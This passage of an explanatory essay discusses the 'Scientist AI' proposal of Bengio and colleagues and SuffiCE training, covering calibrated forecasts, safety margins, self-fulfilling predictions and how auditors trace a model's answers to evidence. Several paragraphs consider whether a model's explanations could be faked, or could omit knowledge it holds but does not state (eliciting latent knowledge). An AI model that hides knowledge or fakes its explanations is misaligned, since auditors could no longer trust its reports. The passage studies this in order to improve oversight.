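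Another objection is that exact Bayesian inference is intractable and real data are finite. The paper proposes leaving a safety margin or declining to answer. If the predictor may be off from the posterior by up to 5 percentage points, an estimate of 33.3% justifies air freight at the buyer's 25% threshold, but an estimate of 28% doesn't. This works only if someone can estimate the error, and the paper leaves the question of how to measure it to future work.

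A forecast can also change the event it predicts. If many captains read that a port will be congested and sail elsewhere, the congestion may never develop. The design treats publishing a forecast as an action whose effects the predictor can estimate, then looks for a probability that would still be right after publication. There may be several such probabilities or none, so separate, auditable software would have to choose what to publish.

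### What training leaves for the auditor

SuffiCE returns one number and doesn't list the evidence that affected it, so an auditor would still have to remove a report and run the model again to see whether that report mattered.

Training on subsets of evidence should at least make such removal tests more reliable. SuffiCE trains a model on many prompts with missing evidence, so a change in the model's answer is more likely to reflect the missing content than an unfamiliar format. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

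The Scientist AI offers more, because it can return the Explainer's statements along with its answer. For the shipping case, these might include a 79% chance that the queue exists, a 50% chance of a late arrival if it does and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The probability of a late arrival would then be

$$0.79 \times 0.50 + 0.21 \times 0.15 \approx 0.43$$

An auditor could dispute the 79% and recalculate, which isn't possible with an ordinary chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues argue that these explanations would also be harder to fake, because the probabilities in them feed directly into the answer and training would penalise statements whose probabilities contradict one another.

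The predictor could also answer directly, without the Explainer, and leave no trace. Each probability in a trace would still come from a neural network whose workings the auditor can't see. The paper concedes that the network might hold knowledge it can't express in words, so a consistent explanation could omit something important. This is part of a wider unsolved problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make a model report what it internally represents as true.

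This kind of trace leads from the answer back to statements such as "there is a queue", but not necessarily to the records that made those statements probable. If the port agent's message is in the question, the auditor can remove it and ask again. If the message was one of millions of training records, its influence is in the network's weights, and the auditor would face the same difficulty as with any other knowledge from training. The author and date labels in the dataset would still make it easier to find the records worth checking.
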